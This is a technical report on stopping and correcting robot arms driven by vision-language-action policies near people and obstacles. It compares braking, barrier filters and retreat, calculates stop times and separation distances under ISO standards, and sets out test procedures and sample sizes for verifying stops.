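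Römer and colleagues compare PACS with the OFF row and conclude that it preserves task success. In the OFF row, the robot follows the same joint trajectories as with PACS but never executes a failsafe stop. This comparison shows that braking barely reduced this policy's success rate, but it doesn't measure the effect of adding the whole system. The ordinary controller without PACS scored 0.91, so adding PACS to this policy would lower its success rate by about 20 percentage points and eliminate half or more of its successes on the Square task.

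The researchers think this loss comes from small errors in converting the policy's gripper movements into joint positions, a step the ordinary controller doesn't need. The simulation can't confirm this, because the ordinary controller also executed eight 50 ms actions per chunk, while the policy's listed setting is two 100 ms actions.

Their tests on a real Franka arm support the explanation. The policies in those tests output joint increments, so no conversion was necessary. With nobody in the workspace, the robot sorted the blocks in 93% of attempts, whether it used PACS or ordinary execution. Each attempt took 21.7 seconds with PACS and 25.2 without it, because PACS computes the fastest trajectory that the joints allow.

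The robot sorted blocks beside a moving hand, took blocks from a hand and put a fork into a mouth, working with a person or a stand-in. On average, it succeeded in 79% of attempts with braking off and 80% with it on, with 30 attempts per setting. With braking off, the robot violated the safety condition 56% of the time. A violation means that harmful contact was possible, not that it occurred. With PACS on, the team recorded no violations. Only one setting used a VLA, the small model SmolVLA, which took blocks from a hand in 77% of attempts without braking and 80% with it. The feeding score comes from tests on a printed face with a hole for the mouth, though the team also demonstrated feeding with a real person.

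The filter needs the whole chunk because a planner that receives one action at a time must either stop at every waypoint or skip some of them. On the Can task, planning one action at a time reduced success from about 80% to about 30%.

### The case for moving away

PACS stops the arm and waits for the hazard to leave. A control barrier function lets the arm keep moving as long as it doesn't approach the hazard too quickly. Let h be the gap between the robot and the hazard, minus a safety margin. At every step, the filter finds the action closest to the policy's own that satisfies

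$$\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$$

With α = 10 per second, the arm may approach at up to 50 cm/s when h is 5 cm and up to 10 cm/s when h is 1 cm. The rule doesn't limit sideways motion, so the arm can slide around an obstacle. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, notes that a valid barrier function covers every motion the robot's dynamics allow, while a reachability check covers only the plans it has analysed. But a neural network trained to approximate a barrier function has no such guarantee until someone verifies it separately.

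Römer and colleagues argue that steering away pushes the robot into out-of-distribution states, from which the policy struggles to recover. In their block-sorting task, the barrier filter succeeded in 43% of attempts and PACS in 80%. In simulation, the barrier filter scored 0.04. That score includes the loss from converting gripper movements, so the fair baseline is 0.70 rather than 0.91, but the drop is still very large.

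Other barrier filters have reduced task success far less. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested one with π0.5 in simulated scenes with mostly moving obstacles. The filter surrounds the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and the obstacle with a sixth, which follows the obstacle in the camera image. The share of episodes in which the obstacle was disturbed fell from 65.6% to 27.3%, while task success fell only from 62.9% to 61.4%. On a small real arm, contacts fell from 11 in 16 attempts to 3 in 16, and completed tasks from 13 to 11. The near-total failure that Römer and colleagues observed probably depends on how the filter and the obstacle move the arm relative to the task.

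Agarwal's filter provides no guarantee for moving obstacles. If it can't find an action that meets all the constraints, it runs the policy's original action, when the arm may be closest to the hazard. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) has a much safer default, which is to make an emergency stop. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) applies the constraint to a whole chunk and shows π0 taking a detour around a fragile bottle.

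The strongest reason to move away is that a rolling cart or a person who isn't looking can still hit an arm that PACS has stopped. But a basic barrier filter doesn't necessarily avoid them either. Unless its formula includes the hazard's speed, the filter requires no retreat until h falls below zero, and then only at a speed of α times the overlap. Agarwal's obstacles moved at 5 cm/s, which an arm with α = 10 can match once the overlap reaches half a centimetre. The same arm would need a 10 cm overlap to match a hand moving at 1 m/s, so the safety margin would have to be at least that large.

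A barrier filter can also leave the robot stuck at the edge of the forbidden region. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes this problem in a remote-controlled robot whose filter blocks further approach but doesn't move the tool away. If the operator keeps steering towards the hazard once the tool is at the boundary, the system takes over, returns the arm to its initial pose, discards the operator's last target and waits for a new authorisation.

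*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) directly compared holding, retreating and making small corrections. In simulation, a robot running OpenVLA, an open-source VLA policy, carried a metal object past a battery. A hazard occurred when the object came within 20 mm of both terminals, where it could cause a short circuit. The table shows the results for one of the paper's three rules for detecting the hazard, and the other two gave similar results.

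| Response to a rejected action | Task success | Episodes with a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45% | 27% |
| Hold still | 15% | 4% |
| Retreat | 43% | 2% |
| Smallest correction, using a barrier | 47% | 14% |

Holding prevented most hazards but also most successes. The battery stayed where it was, so the policy kept proposing a similar motion and the filter kept rejecting it. The smallest correction preserved success but left the object near the terminals, where later errors could cause a hazard. Retreating gave the best balance between avoiding hazards and completing the task.

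*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with stopping. For each action, its filter randomly samples joint positions around the current one, tests them for collisions in a simulator and cuts away the colliding parts until a mostly collision-free region remains. If an action might leave this region, the filter shortens it but keeps its direction, a technique called action masking. If the filter can't establish a safe enough region in time, it moves the arm towards the centre of the best region it has found.

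On a simulated task in a cluttered bin, the unfiltered policy succeeded in 73% of attempts and was in collision during 31% of time steps. With X-Safe, it succeeded in 66% of attempts and was in collision during 0.04% of time steps. With RAIL, an earlier filter based on reachability, it succeeded in 53% of attempts. When Beaudin and colleagues replaced X-Safe's move to the centre with a stop, success fell from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck near obstacles. Moving away did not always free the arm. On a real arm, X-Safe prevented all collisions in 25 attempts, but some attempts failed because the policy and the filter kept pushing the arm in nearly opposite directions.

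X-Safe's guarantee covers scenes in which objects stay still or move only occasionally. It is also probabilistic, and weakens as the chunk gets longer. For one action, the chance that more than 2% of the region is in collision is at most 0.5%. For 25 actions, the chance that this is true of at least one region could be as high as 12.5%.

These results are compatible with those of PACS, which Römer and colleagues designed for moving obstacles, leaving stationary ones to future work. A person's hand usually moves away, so an arm that waits can finish its task, but waiting doesn't help when the obstacle is a battery or a bottle. For a hand in the arm's path, the evidence favours path-consistent braking as the first response. If the hazard hasn't moved after a few seconds, the robot needs a new plan, and if something is approaching the stationary arm, the robot may need to retreat. A retreat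 needs a separate safety check because the arm could back into someone else.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

When the gripper is holding an object, braking adds to the force it must withstand. With the limits above, a gripper half a metre from the joint can brake at 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity. If it is lowering the object, it must support about one and a half times the object's weight while it stops. A stop that is safe with an empty gripper may cause it to drop a heavy or slippery object, so the acceleration limit should depend on the load.

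The gripper has to stop with the arm. Suppose action 30 opens the gripper over a box, but the arm comes to rest at action 28. If the client sends gripper commands on a separate schedule, the gripper still opens and drops the object outside the box. The client should freeze the gripper's current command, including its force, until the arm moves again. A Category 0 stop may also cut power to the gripper, which then needs a spring or a self-locking mechanism to hold its load.

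If the arm has pinned a hand against the table, holding still keeps the hand trapped. A position controller may keep pressing, because its target can lie beyond the point where the hand blocked the arm. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which the safe contact force was up to 20 times higher for a person free to move away than for one who was clamped. Their framework therefore predicts whether a contact could clamp someone. It checks, among other things, whether the gap between the robot and a surface is narrower than the body part and whether the robot is moving towards that surface.

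If clamping is possible, the framework slows the arm in advance. In Römer and colleagues' handover task, the energy limit for a hand was 0.265 joules for free contact and 0.014 joules for clamping. For a moving mass of 2 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.5 and 0.12 m/s. Slowing the arm limits the initial impact, but Thumm and colleagues leave the sustained squeezing force to a separate reaction system. After detecting a clamp, that system has to reduce the force or back the arm away, because cutting the power may only lock the brakes while the hand is still clamped.

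A Category 0 stop makes a two-legged robot fall. Ding and colleagues at Siemens studied this problem with a Unitree G1 humanoid in a small work cell. The robot's safe state is standing still under active control, which requires power, working sensors and working balance software. Braking too hard can also topple it. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first. They measured 0.3 to 1.0 seconds from receiving the command to standing still.

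Ding and colleagues interrupted communication with the humanoid robot in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials it came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to establish how often the stop would fail. In a comparable stop system for ordinary machinery, the two switches that cut the power have a calculated rate of about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. The team could not calculate such a rate for the humanoid because its stop depends on the manufacturer's balance program and on a computer that isn't rated for safety. Until someone can calculate one, people need a barrier, enough distance or similar protection from the robot falling as well as from its arms.

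## Calculating and testing the time from hazard to standstill

An arm that stops within 125 ms of a stop command can still hit someone, because much of the delay may come before the command. To calculate how far away a person must be for the arm to stop in time, an engineer adds up every delay from the hazard's appearance to standstill and converts the total into a distance. Tests on the real robot then show whether the sum left out any delays.

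### Adding up the delays

The total time has five parts:

$$T = t_{\text{sense}} + t_{\text{judge}} + t_{\text{send}} + t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{stop}}$$

The table gives example values for an arm with a fast person detector and a client that checks for a veto before every action.

| Part | What it includes | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | waiting for the next image, exposure, transfer to the judge | 50 ms |
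| Judge | computation, plus any wait while it finishes an earlier image | 40 ms |
| Transmission | sending the veto to the program that enforces it | 10 ms |
| Wait inside the chunk | time until that program next checks for a veto | 20 ms |
| Stopping | from the stop command to standstill | 125 ms |
| Total | | 245 ms |

The first three values are illustrative and assume that the judge finishes processing each image before the next one arrives. A slower judge may still be processing an earlier image when the hazard appears, and the delay can then reach almost twice the time it takes to process one image.

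The stopping time comes from the earlier calculation, which used the planning limits of a Franka arm and a gripper speed of half a metre per second. Stopping takes longer at higher speeds, with heavier loads and with the arm stretched out. For a real assessment, an engineer should use the manufacturer's stopping data for the worst combination of speed, load and reach that the task allows, and confirm it by measurement.

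As with the policy's reaction time, the calculation must use the longest value for each part. Computing and network delays have no clear maximum, so engineers often use a high percentile instead. If each of the five parts exceeds its 99th percentile in 1 of 100 stops, the total can exceed the sum of those percentiles in up to 5 of 100.

### Converting time into distance

In industry, speed and separation monitoring is the usual way to protect people from a moving robot without a fence. The robot may move while someone is nearby, but it has to stop before that person can reach it. The method has its own clause in the 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices*. At constant speeds, its formula for the required distance is

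$$S_p = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v_h | the person's speed towards the robot, 1.6 m/s unless a sensor measures it |
| T_r | the time before braking starts, which is the first four parts of the sum above |
| T_s | the stopping time |
| v_r | the robot's speed towards the person |
| S_s | the distance the robot travels while stopping |
| C | how far a body part can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it |
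| Z_d, Z_r | the uncertainty in the person's and the robot's measured positions |

The person keeps walking the whole time, including while the robot brakes. A system with verified braking, such as the one by Römer and colleagues, accounts for this movement in each planned stop.

ISO (2025) has since moved most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications. Clause 5.14.5 covers speed and separation monitoring, and Annex L covers the separation distance. The annex is normative, so anyone claiming conformity has to follow it.

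The standard applies only to workplaces where the public is excluded and the people near the robot are working adults, so it does not cover household robots. The formula is still useful for a robot that folds laundry in a home, but the standard cannot be used to claim that the robot is safe, and a running child may exceed 1.6 m/s.

ISO 10218-2 also refers to ISO 13855, which sets distances for sensors and guards on all kinds of machines. Because ISO 10218-2 cites the 2010 edition by date, that edition still applies under it. The newer edition calculates the distance as S = K × T + D + Z, where K is the person's speed, T is the total time including stopping, D is how far someone can reach past the sensor's boundary, and Z covers the uncertainties. According to the trade site Motion and Mechatronics, S must be at least 10 cm, and the new edition also covers distances that change during operation.

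The reaching distance can matter as much as the delays. *3D detection zone* (2026), published by DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's accident insurers, gives an example in which a camera system guards an industrial robot. A person walking at 1.6 m/s advances 48 cm during the total time of 0.3 seconds. If the sensor reliably detects objects 55 mm across, it can detect a forearm, and the required distance is 97 cm. If it detects only objects of 70 mm or more, it can miss an outstretched arm, and the required distance rises to 145 cm, the same increase that another 0.3 seconds of delay would cause.

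### The same veto handled in three ways

The example uses the arm from the table, moving at 0.5 m/s towards a person who walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. It uses DGUV's reach and uncertainty values for the better sensor, rounded up to 50 cm. The cases differ only in how the veto takes effect.

| How the veto takes effect | Longest wait | Hazard to standstill | Person advances | Arm advances | Required distance |
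|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client checks before every action | 20 ms | 245 ms | 39 cm | 9 cm | 98 cm |
| The client checks after every 25 actions | 500 ms | 725 ms | 116 cm | 33 cm | 199 cm |
| The judge changes the policy's instruction to "stop" | 620 ms | 845 ms | 135 cm | 39 cm | 224 cm |

During the wait alone, the person advances 3 cm in the first case, 80 cm in the second and 99 cm in the third. The third wait is the policy's longest reaction time at s = 25. The 224 cm figure holds only if the policy obeys the instruction, which is not guaranteed. Without a judge, the total loses its first 100 ms and falls to 745 ms, but the policy then also has to recognise the danger itself.

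Every 100 ms of delay before braking adds 21 cm to the required distance, 16 cm for the person's movement and 5 cm for the arm's. Checking at the next action instead of at the end of the 25 actions therefore shortens the required distance by about a metre.

Even in the best case, the arm has to stop when someone is still almost a metre away, which rules out working together at one table. Slowing the arm helps only a little because most of the distance comes from the person's movement and reach. A robot that hands objects to people therefore needs limits on contact energy, like those described earlier, and cannot rely on separation alone.

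If the arm took 500 ms to brake instead of 125 ms, the total for the first case would be 620 ms and the required distance about 168 cm, assuming steady deceleration. Braking would then take up most of the time, so faster software could save little of it.

### When the judge takes longer than the chunk

Large models can recognise many more kinds of danger than the fast judge in the example, but they take longer. Zhou and colleagues measured how often the models in NavGPT-3 produce a decision. Their action policy, with 8 billion parameters, took 0.78 seconds per step on average. GPT-6 Astra, as the Planner with only basic tools, took 3.3 seconds per decision. Claude Opus 5, with tools for mapping and returning to earlier places, took 19.3 seconds. These times exclude communication and braking.

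The table shows what happens if a judge takes this long to veto after the hazard appears. The wait inside the chunk and the stopping time are unchanged.

| Hazard to veto | Total if the veto waits for the next action | Total if it waits for 25 actions | Time saved by the earlier check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.25 s | 0.73 s | 66% |
| 0.78 s | 0.93 s | 1.41 s | 34% |
| 3.3 s | 3.45 s | 3.93 s | 12% |
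| 19.3 s | 19.45 s | 19.93 s | 2% |

The judge is the larger delay if it takes longer than the wait inside the chunk, which is 500 ms at s = 25. A person walks more than 5 metres in 3.3 seconds, so a judge that takes that long is no use against someone walking towards the arm, whatever the chunk length. A model that only checks whether a hand is in the way would probably be faster than one that plans a route, but it would have to be many times faster to compete with a simple person detector. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a safety measure that adds delay can make a correct decision useless.

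Shortening the chunks is often the wrong fix. If the client reads vetoes only between chunks, reducing s from 25 to 10 saves up to 300 ms, which is 8% of the total with the 3.3-second judge. If the client already checks before every action, a smaller s saves nothing, because the client doesn't wait for the chunk to end before reading a veto. A smaller s would still make the policy itself react faster, but at the risk of the stalling described earlier.

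### Stops measured on a walking robot

Zhou and colleagues also measured complete stops on the four-legged Go2. A soft obstacle entered a protected zone while the robot was walking, and a LiDAR (a laser distance sensor) detected it. Sometimes the Planner was busy when the obstacle entered. They ran 30 trials of each setup, two for each combination of five routes and three event timings. They counted the robot as halted only once its independently measured speed had stayed below a threshold for a fixed time, not when it accepted a stop command.

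| Setup | Missed stops | 95th percentile of halt time |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with tools, no runtime | 9 of 30 | 2,150 ms |
| Planner and policy take turns, stop at the next regular step | 7 of 30 | 1,840 ms |
| Planner and policy run together, stop at the next regular step | 5 of 30 | 1,310 ms |
| Planner and policy take turns, immediate stop | 2 of 30 | 420 ms |
| Planner and policy run together, immediate stop | 0 of 30 | 180 ms |

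All four setups with a runtime used the same LiDAR detections and the same models, so the differences in halt time come from how the software handled the event. Running the Planner and the policy together cut the halt time from 1,840 to 1,310 ms. Stopping immediately, without running the two together, cut it to 420 ms. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.9 m in 1,840 ms and 0.29 m in 180 ms.

The slower setups are probably worse than their times suggest, because the times presumably cover only the trials in which the robot stopped. In every row but the last, the robot missed more than 5% of the stops, so the 95th percentile would be infinite if missed stops counted as endless. With 30 trials, the percentile also depends on the two or three slowest ones.

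The trials show the downside of leaving a stop command in a queue, but they don't show how a veto works within a chunk of 50 actions, because the Go2 follows only one waypoint per prediction.

### What added latency does to the task

Inference latency affects the task even when it doesn't affect a veto. In *VLALAGBENCH*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this by adding controlled delays of 0 to 250 ms to three VLA policies in a simulator. The robot had to drop a package into a moving basket, set a bowl down on a moving plate, pick a bowl up from a moving cabinet, or open a drawer in a moving cabinet. It executed five actions per chunk at 20 actions per second, and each result comes from 200 attempts.

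The simulator turns latency into whole control periods, so 100 ms becomes two periods, during which the target keeps moving.

When π0.5 ran synchronously and targets moved at 0.1 m/s, a latency of 100 ms reduced success at setting down the bowl from 71.5% to 40.5%, but success at picking it up only from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets were almost still, even 200 ms changed the results by only a few percentage points. A benchmark with stationary objects can therefore miss most of the effect of latency.

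Wen and colleagues traced the losses to two causes, one of which is that the policy acts on old images. The bowl has to land within 3 cm of the plate's centre, and the plate moves 2 cm in 200 ms. On average, the image used to choose an action is (s − 1)/2 + d control periods old. For the arm with s = 25 and d = 6, that is 18 periods, or 360 ms, in which the plate would move 3.6 cm.

The other cause is that the arm pauses during synchronous execution. At 200 ms of latency, these pauses slowed its approach to the basket by 34%. Asynchronous execution at the same latency raised π0.5's success rate with the basket from 48.5% to 81.5%, but GR00T N1.7, another VLA policy, improved only from 30% to 32%.

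A small test on a real arm gave similar results. The robot succeeded in every attempt with stationary targets. When a small bag moved at 2 cm per second, raising the latency from 267 to 467 ms reduced successful grasps from three of five to none. Five attempts per setting are too few to measure the size of the effect.

To reduce testing, the team fitted a model that treats added latency like a faster target. At latencies left out of the fit, its predictions of π0.5's success rate were typically off by 5.7 percentage points. An engineer could use it to choose s and an execution mode for a new server without repeating every test.

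VLALagBench measures whether the robot completes a task in time, not how quickly the arm can stop. It injects no vetoes, so a policy could score well even if its client ignored every stop command until the end of the chunk. However, an engineer can reuse the benchmark's method of adding latency in a test that does inject vetoes.

### A test procedure

The following procedure measures the time and distance from veto to standstill on the finished robot. Nobody should be within reach of the arm during the trials.

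1. **Set the hardest conditions the task allows.** Use the highest speed, the heaviest load and the furthest reach, with the real policy performing a real task. An arm that happens to be almost still when the veto arrives will make the results look better than they are.
2. **Inject vetoes at random times.** Draw each time evenly from at least one full cycle of s actions. A veto every 5 seconds would be a poor test of a robot that starts a chunk every 500 ms, because it would always arrive at the same point in the chunk.
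3. **Aim some vetoes at critical moments.** With d = 6 and s = 25, about a quarter of random vetoes arrive during inference. Very short windows need deliberate tests. If a fault occurs only when a veto arrives in a particular millisecond of the 500 ms cycle, it takes about 1,500 random trials to have a 95% chance of hitting it once. Inject vetoes just after the client sends a request, just before the reply arrives and while the client merges the new chunk.
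4. **Add latency spikes.** Delay some of the policy server's replies by 100 ms, some by 300 ms and some by a second. The longest delay matters because the robot runs out of actions after half a second. A veto that takes effect at the next action should stop the arm equally fast in all these cases. If the stopping time grows with the delay, some part of the veto's path is waiting for the policy.
5. **Record every stage on one clock.** Log the veto, its arrival at the client, the last motion command that the controller accepted and the moment of standstill. Define standstill before the trials as a speed below a set limit for a set time.
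6. **Measure the motion independently.** Joint sensors are convenient, but they don't show a gripper that is still swinging. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications*, a test protocol from a European project on robot safety, uses a high-speed camera. Record the distance travelled as well as the time.
7. **Keep watching after the stop.** Leave the veto in force for longer than the longest delay you added. If the arm moves again, a late chunk has probably bypassed the version check.
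8. **Repeat the test with a physical hazard.** Injected vetoes leave out the sensor and the judge. Move a padded dummy hand into the arm's path at random times, and measure from the moment it crosses the boundary. Include harmless movements nearby, as Zhou and colleagues did, to find out how often the robot stops for no reason.

For each condition, the results should include the longest time and distance, the 95th and 99th percentiles, and the number of missed stops. A missed stop counts as longer than any measured time. An average over all conditions can hide the one in which the veto fails. If four in five vetoes take 150 ms and the rest take 600 ms, the mean is only 240 ms.

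The engineer should then compare the longest measured time with the calculated total. If the measured time is longer, the calculation omits or underestimates a delay. If it is much shorter, the trials may not have included the worst moment, and the engineer should keep the calculated value.

### How many trials a bound needs

Ten successful trials are weak evidence that 99% of vetoes stop the arm within 250 ms. An arm that misses this limit 10% of the time still has a 35% chance of passing all ten.

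If a share p of all stops is late, the chance that n independent trials include no late stop is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance has to be at most 5%, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Claim | Trials needed without a late stop |
|---|---|
| 90% of stops are within the bound | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

The same numbers apply if the engineer uses the longest observed time as the bound. By this calculation, the Go2's true miss rate could be almost 10% even though it missed no stops in 30 trials.

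An engineer who plans to tolerate one late stop can still support the 99% claim, but needs 473 trials instead of 299. Adding trials only after seeing a failure, and stopping as soon as the count looks good, would lower the confidence below 95%.

At ten seconds per trial, 299 trials take about 50 minutes and 2,995 take more than eight hours. Each condition needs its own full set of trials, so 299 stops with an empty gripper don't support a claim about a loaded one. A software update that affects the veto's path requires new trials.

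No practical number of trials can show that a stop is reliable enough for people to depend on it alone. ISO 13849-1, which ISO 10218-2 cites for safety-related controls, grades these controls by their rate of dangerous failures. Performance level d, a common requirement for robots, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Testing alone would take three million hours without a failure to demonstrate this, or more than 340 years on one robot. Engineers instead combine known failure rates of components with duplicate channels and automatic fault detection. An ordinary computer running a VLA client does not provide these safeguards.

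## Revising the rest of a chunk instead of stopping

When a veto doesn't concern a person, for example because a cup has slid a few centimetres or the camera has been knocked, a full stop delays the task without protecting anyone. The client can revise the remaining actions instead. Its options, ordered from keeping most of the old plan to keeping none of it, are to slow the actions down, run only the first few, correct each one, or discard them all and request a new chunk.

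All four responses leave the arm moving, and none of the systems described here guarantees that the arm will avoid a person, so it still needs to stop when a hand is in its path.

### Slowing and shortening the chunk

*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that decides how much of each chunk a robot runs and how large its movements are. The program uses the joint readings and recent actions to calculate where the gripper should appear in the camera image and how the image should change. If the arm has moved but the image hasn't changed, the image is probably old. The program also checks the chunk itself, including the direction, smoothness and size of its movements.

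Each check can set a scale λ and a maximum number of actions h. The robot then runs

$$\hat a_i = \lambda_{\text{image}}\,\lambda_{\text{chunk}}\,a_i \qquad \text{for } i < \min(h_{\text{image}},\, h_{\text{chunk}})$$

Suppose the image check sets a scale of 0.5 and a limit of ten actions, and the chunk check sets a scale of 0.8 and a limit of six. The robot runs six actions at 40% of their size, then requests a new chunk. The program doesn't scale the gripper command, so the gripper keeps its grip.

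Scaling position increments shrinks the robot's whole path, whereas path-consistent braking slows the robot along the original path. Suppose the arm is due to rise 10 cm and then move sideways over a box 8 cm high right beside it. With the increments scaled to 40%, the arm rises only 4 cm before moving sideways, and hits the box. Path-consistent braking would still raise it the full 10 cm. If the actions are absolute positions, scaling makes no sense, because 40% of a position is a different place.

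Yu and colleagues tested ActFovea with π0 on 40 simulated LIBERO tasks, with 2,000 episodes per condition. They added a smooth drift to the actions, delayed the images by three frames, or covered parts of the images with a chequered pattern. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Method | No disturbance | Drifting actions | Late images | Covered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 93.0 | 83.1 | 76.2 | 49.3 |
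| ActFovea | 93.8 | 90.1 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| Always run a short chunk | 91.7 | 89.9 | 70.7 | 32.4 |
| Hold still while images look old | 93.1 | 84.9 | 0.0 | 48.5 |

Always running short chunks worked almost as well as ActFovea against drift, because each new chunk replaced the drifting actions. With faulty images, short chunks were worse than no protection, probably because the policy used the faulty images more often. Shortening a chunk therefore helps only if the next image is better than the last. Holding still failed completely with late images, because the delay never ended and the robot never resumed.

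The results don't show how much slowing the arm contributes. When images were covered, most of ActFovea's gain came from repairing them, and success fell to 16.0% when it couldn't use the repaired images. None of the disturbances moved an object or put anything in the arm's way.

When the images froze permanently, ActFovea halted the robot in all 2,000 episodes, after an average of two more actions. Without ActFovea's rule for holding still, the robot continued for another 259 actions. Before holding the robot still, ActFovea may run one small action in reverse. Yu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee against collisions, so a robot near people would need a separate check of the space behind the arm.

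### Correcting every action

A client can also keep the chunk and adjust each action just before it runs. Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Leave No Observation Behind*, do this with a small network that runs in every control period. Their method is called A2C2, short for asynchronous action chunk correction:

$$a^{\text{exec}}_{t+k} = a^{\text{base}}_{t+k} + \Delta a\,(o_{t+k},\; a^{\text{base}}_{t+k},\; k,\; z)$$

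The policy generates the chunk from an observation at time t, but the network computes the correction Δa using the newest observation o, taken at time t + k. The network also receives the planned action, that action's position k in the chunk and, with a VLA policy, some of the policy's internal features z.

To train the correction network, the researchers run the trained policy on the demonstrations it learned from. They subtract each action the policy predicts from the one the demonstrator took at that moment, and the network learns to predict the difference. This needs no new demonstrations and leaves the policy unchanged. The correction network has 32 million parameters when used with SmolVLA, which has 450 million.

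With this method, success rates in the fast-moving Kinetix tasks barely changed as inference delay increased. The table gives success rates in per cent, using this report's symbols for inference delay and execution horizon.

| Setting | Plain switching | Real-time chunking | A2C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0, s = 1 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 90.3 |
| d = 1, s = 7 | 75.7 | 80.2 | 87.8 |
| d = 4, s = 4 | 51.2 | 62.9 | 86.5 |

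On LIBERO tasks with SmolVLA, s = 40 and d = 10, A2C2 raised the success rate from 64.4% to 84.2%. Sendai and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation and list unfamiliar situations and more dynamic manipulation tasks as future work.

For an arm with s = 25, such a network could shorten the longest reaction time from 620 ms to little more than one control period. However, it learns to imitate demonstrators, and ordinary demonstrations rarely include a hand in the way, so its corrections may be fast but still not avoid the hand.

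The client has to apply the network's corrections before its last check for a veto. Otherwise, it could replace a vetoed action with "stay still" and then add a correction that moves the arm.

Corrections can also spoil a motion that would have succeeded. *CereVLA* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with SmolVLA on the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. Its correction network rescued 13.25% of episodes and spoiled 13.00%, so it gained almost nothing overall. CereVLA adds a model that predicts the effect of each correction and drops those that look harmful, which raised the rescued share to 15.5% and cut the spoiled share to 6.75%. In 40 attempts per condition, a small real arm succeeded 57.5% of the time without corrections, 82.5% with all corrections and 90.0% with only the selected ones.

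Zeng and colleagues use "veto" to mean dropping a correction. The arm then runs the policy's original action and keeps moving, so a veto is not a safety stop.

*VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the per-step program more freedom by treating the chunk as a reference path. A small policy uses that path, the robot's position, and the positions and sizes of nearby obstacles to choose each action. The researchers trained it by trial and error, rewarding it for staying near the path but not for keeping to its timing, so the arm can wait or take a detour. Across six simulated settings with obstacles, the robot completed 52.8% of its attempts without a collision, compared with 23.7% for the best alternative. Collision rates still ranged from 8% to 34%, so the robot would also need a separate way to stop.

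### Discarding the chunk and guiding its replacement

Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Corrector*, discard the rest of a chunk when the scene stops changing as expected. A monitoring network with about 40 million parameters predicts how the policy's internal representation of the image, Z, should change after each action. The monitor compares the direction of this change with the direction of the real one:

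$$E = 1 - \cos(\Delta Z_{\text{expected}},\, \Delta Z_{\text{actual}})$$

E is 0 if the directions agree and 1 if they are unrelated. The monitor interrupts the chunk when E stays above a threshold for five steps in a row. The threshold is the median of the last 15 values of E plus three times their typical distance from that median. Because the threshold depends on recent values, a problem that develops slowly can raise it along with E and go undetected.

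After an interruption, the client empties the queue and requests a new chunk. For this one request, a second term steers the denoising towards

$$\Delta Z_{\text{target}} = \Delta Z_{\text{expected}} - \Delta Z_{\text{actual}}$$

For example, if the gripper should have moved 3 cm to the right but a nudge moved it 1 cm to the left, the target corresponds to a 4 cm move to the right. At each denoising step, the program predicts the visual effect of the chunk's first action and adjusts the network's output to bring that effect closer to the target.

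Pan and colleagues measured the timing on a data-centre graphics card:

| Operation | Average time |
|---|---|
| One check by the monitor | 27 ms |
| Ordinary policy call | 232 ms |
| Guided policy call | 243 ms |

The checks run while the arm moves, so they delay the control loop by less than 0.01 ms. However, the monitor waits for five high scores before it interrupts the arm. The team's real arm runs ten actions per second, so the fifth high score comes about 400 ms after the first. The guided chunk arrives 243 ms later, about 640 ms after the first high score. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 20 cm before the monitor interrupts it. This is fast enough to save many failing grasps, but too slow to protect a person's hand in the arm's path.

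The clearest evidence that the guidance helps comes from a test with π0.5 on MetaWorld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Each method ran for 2,500 episodes and computed new chunks while the arm moved.

| Method | Success | Policy calls per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time chunking on a fixed schedule | 61.3% | 3.85 |
| Ordinary replan when the monitor interrupts | 62.4% | 4.08 |
| The same, with guidance in a random direction | 61.9% | 4.12 |
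| The same, with guidance towards the target | 67.1% | 3.88 |

Choosing when to replan was little or no better than replanning on a fixed schedule, but steering the new chunk in a useful direction added about five percentage points.

Interruptions helped more when the policy would otherwise run all 50 actions of every chunk. Success rose from 48.7% without interruptions to 60.4% with ordinary replanning and 64.4% with guidance. Other tables in the paper list 58.7% for the guided system at the same horizon, with no explanation for the difference, so this test is weaker evidence for the guidance.

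On the real arm, VLA-Corrector raised success from 55.6% to 73.3% over 180 attempts per method. The largest gain, from 40.0% to 68.3% over 60 attempts per method, came in tasks where someone moved the object or its destination during the motion.

Zeng and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit. When they ran VLA-Corrector on LIBERO-10, π0.5's success stayed at 92.0% and SmolVLA's fell from 46.3% to 20.5%. Their setup may be responsible, because the monitor needs suitable training data. In Pan and colleagues' own tests on MetaWorld, a monitor trained on LIBERO demonstrations added 3 points, while one trained on MetaWorld demonstrations added 10. It is therefore safer to test the monitor on the actual robot and task before relying on it.

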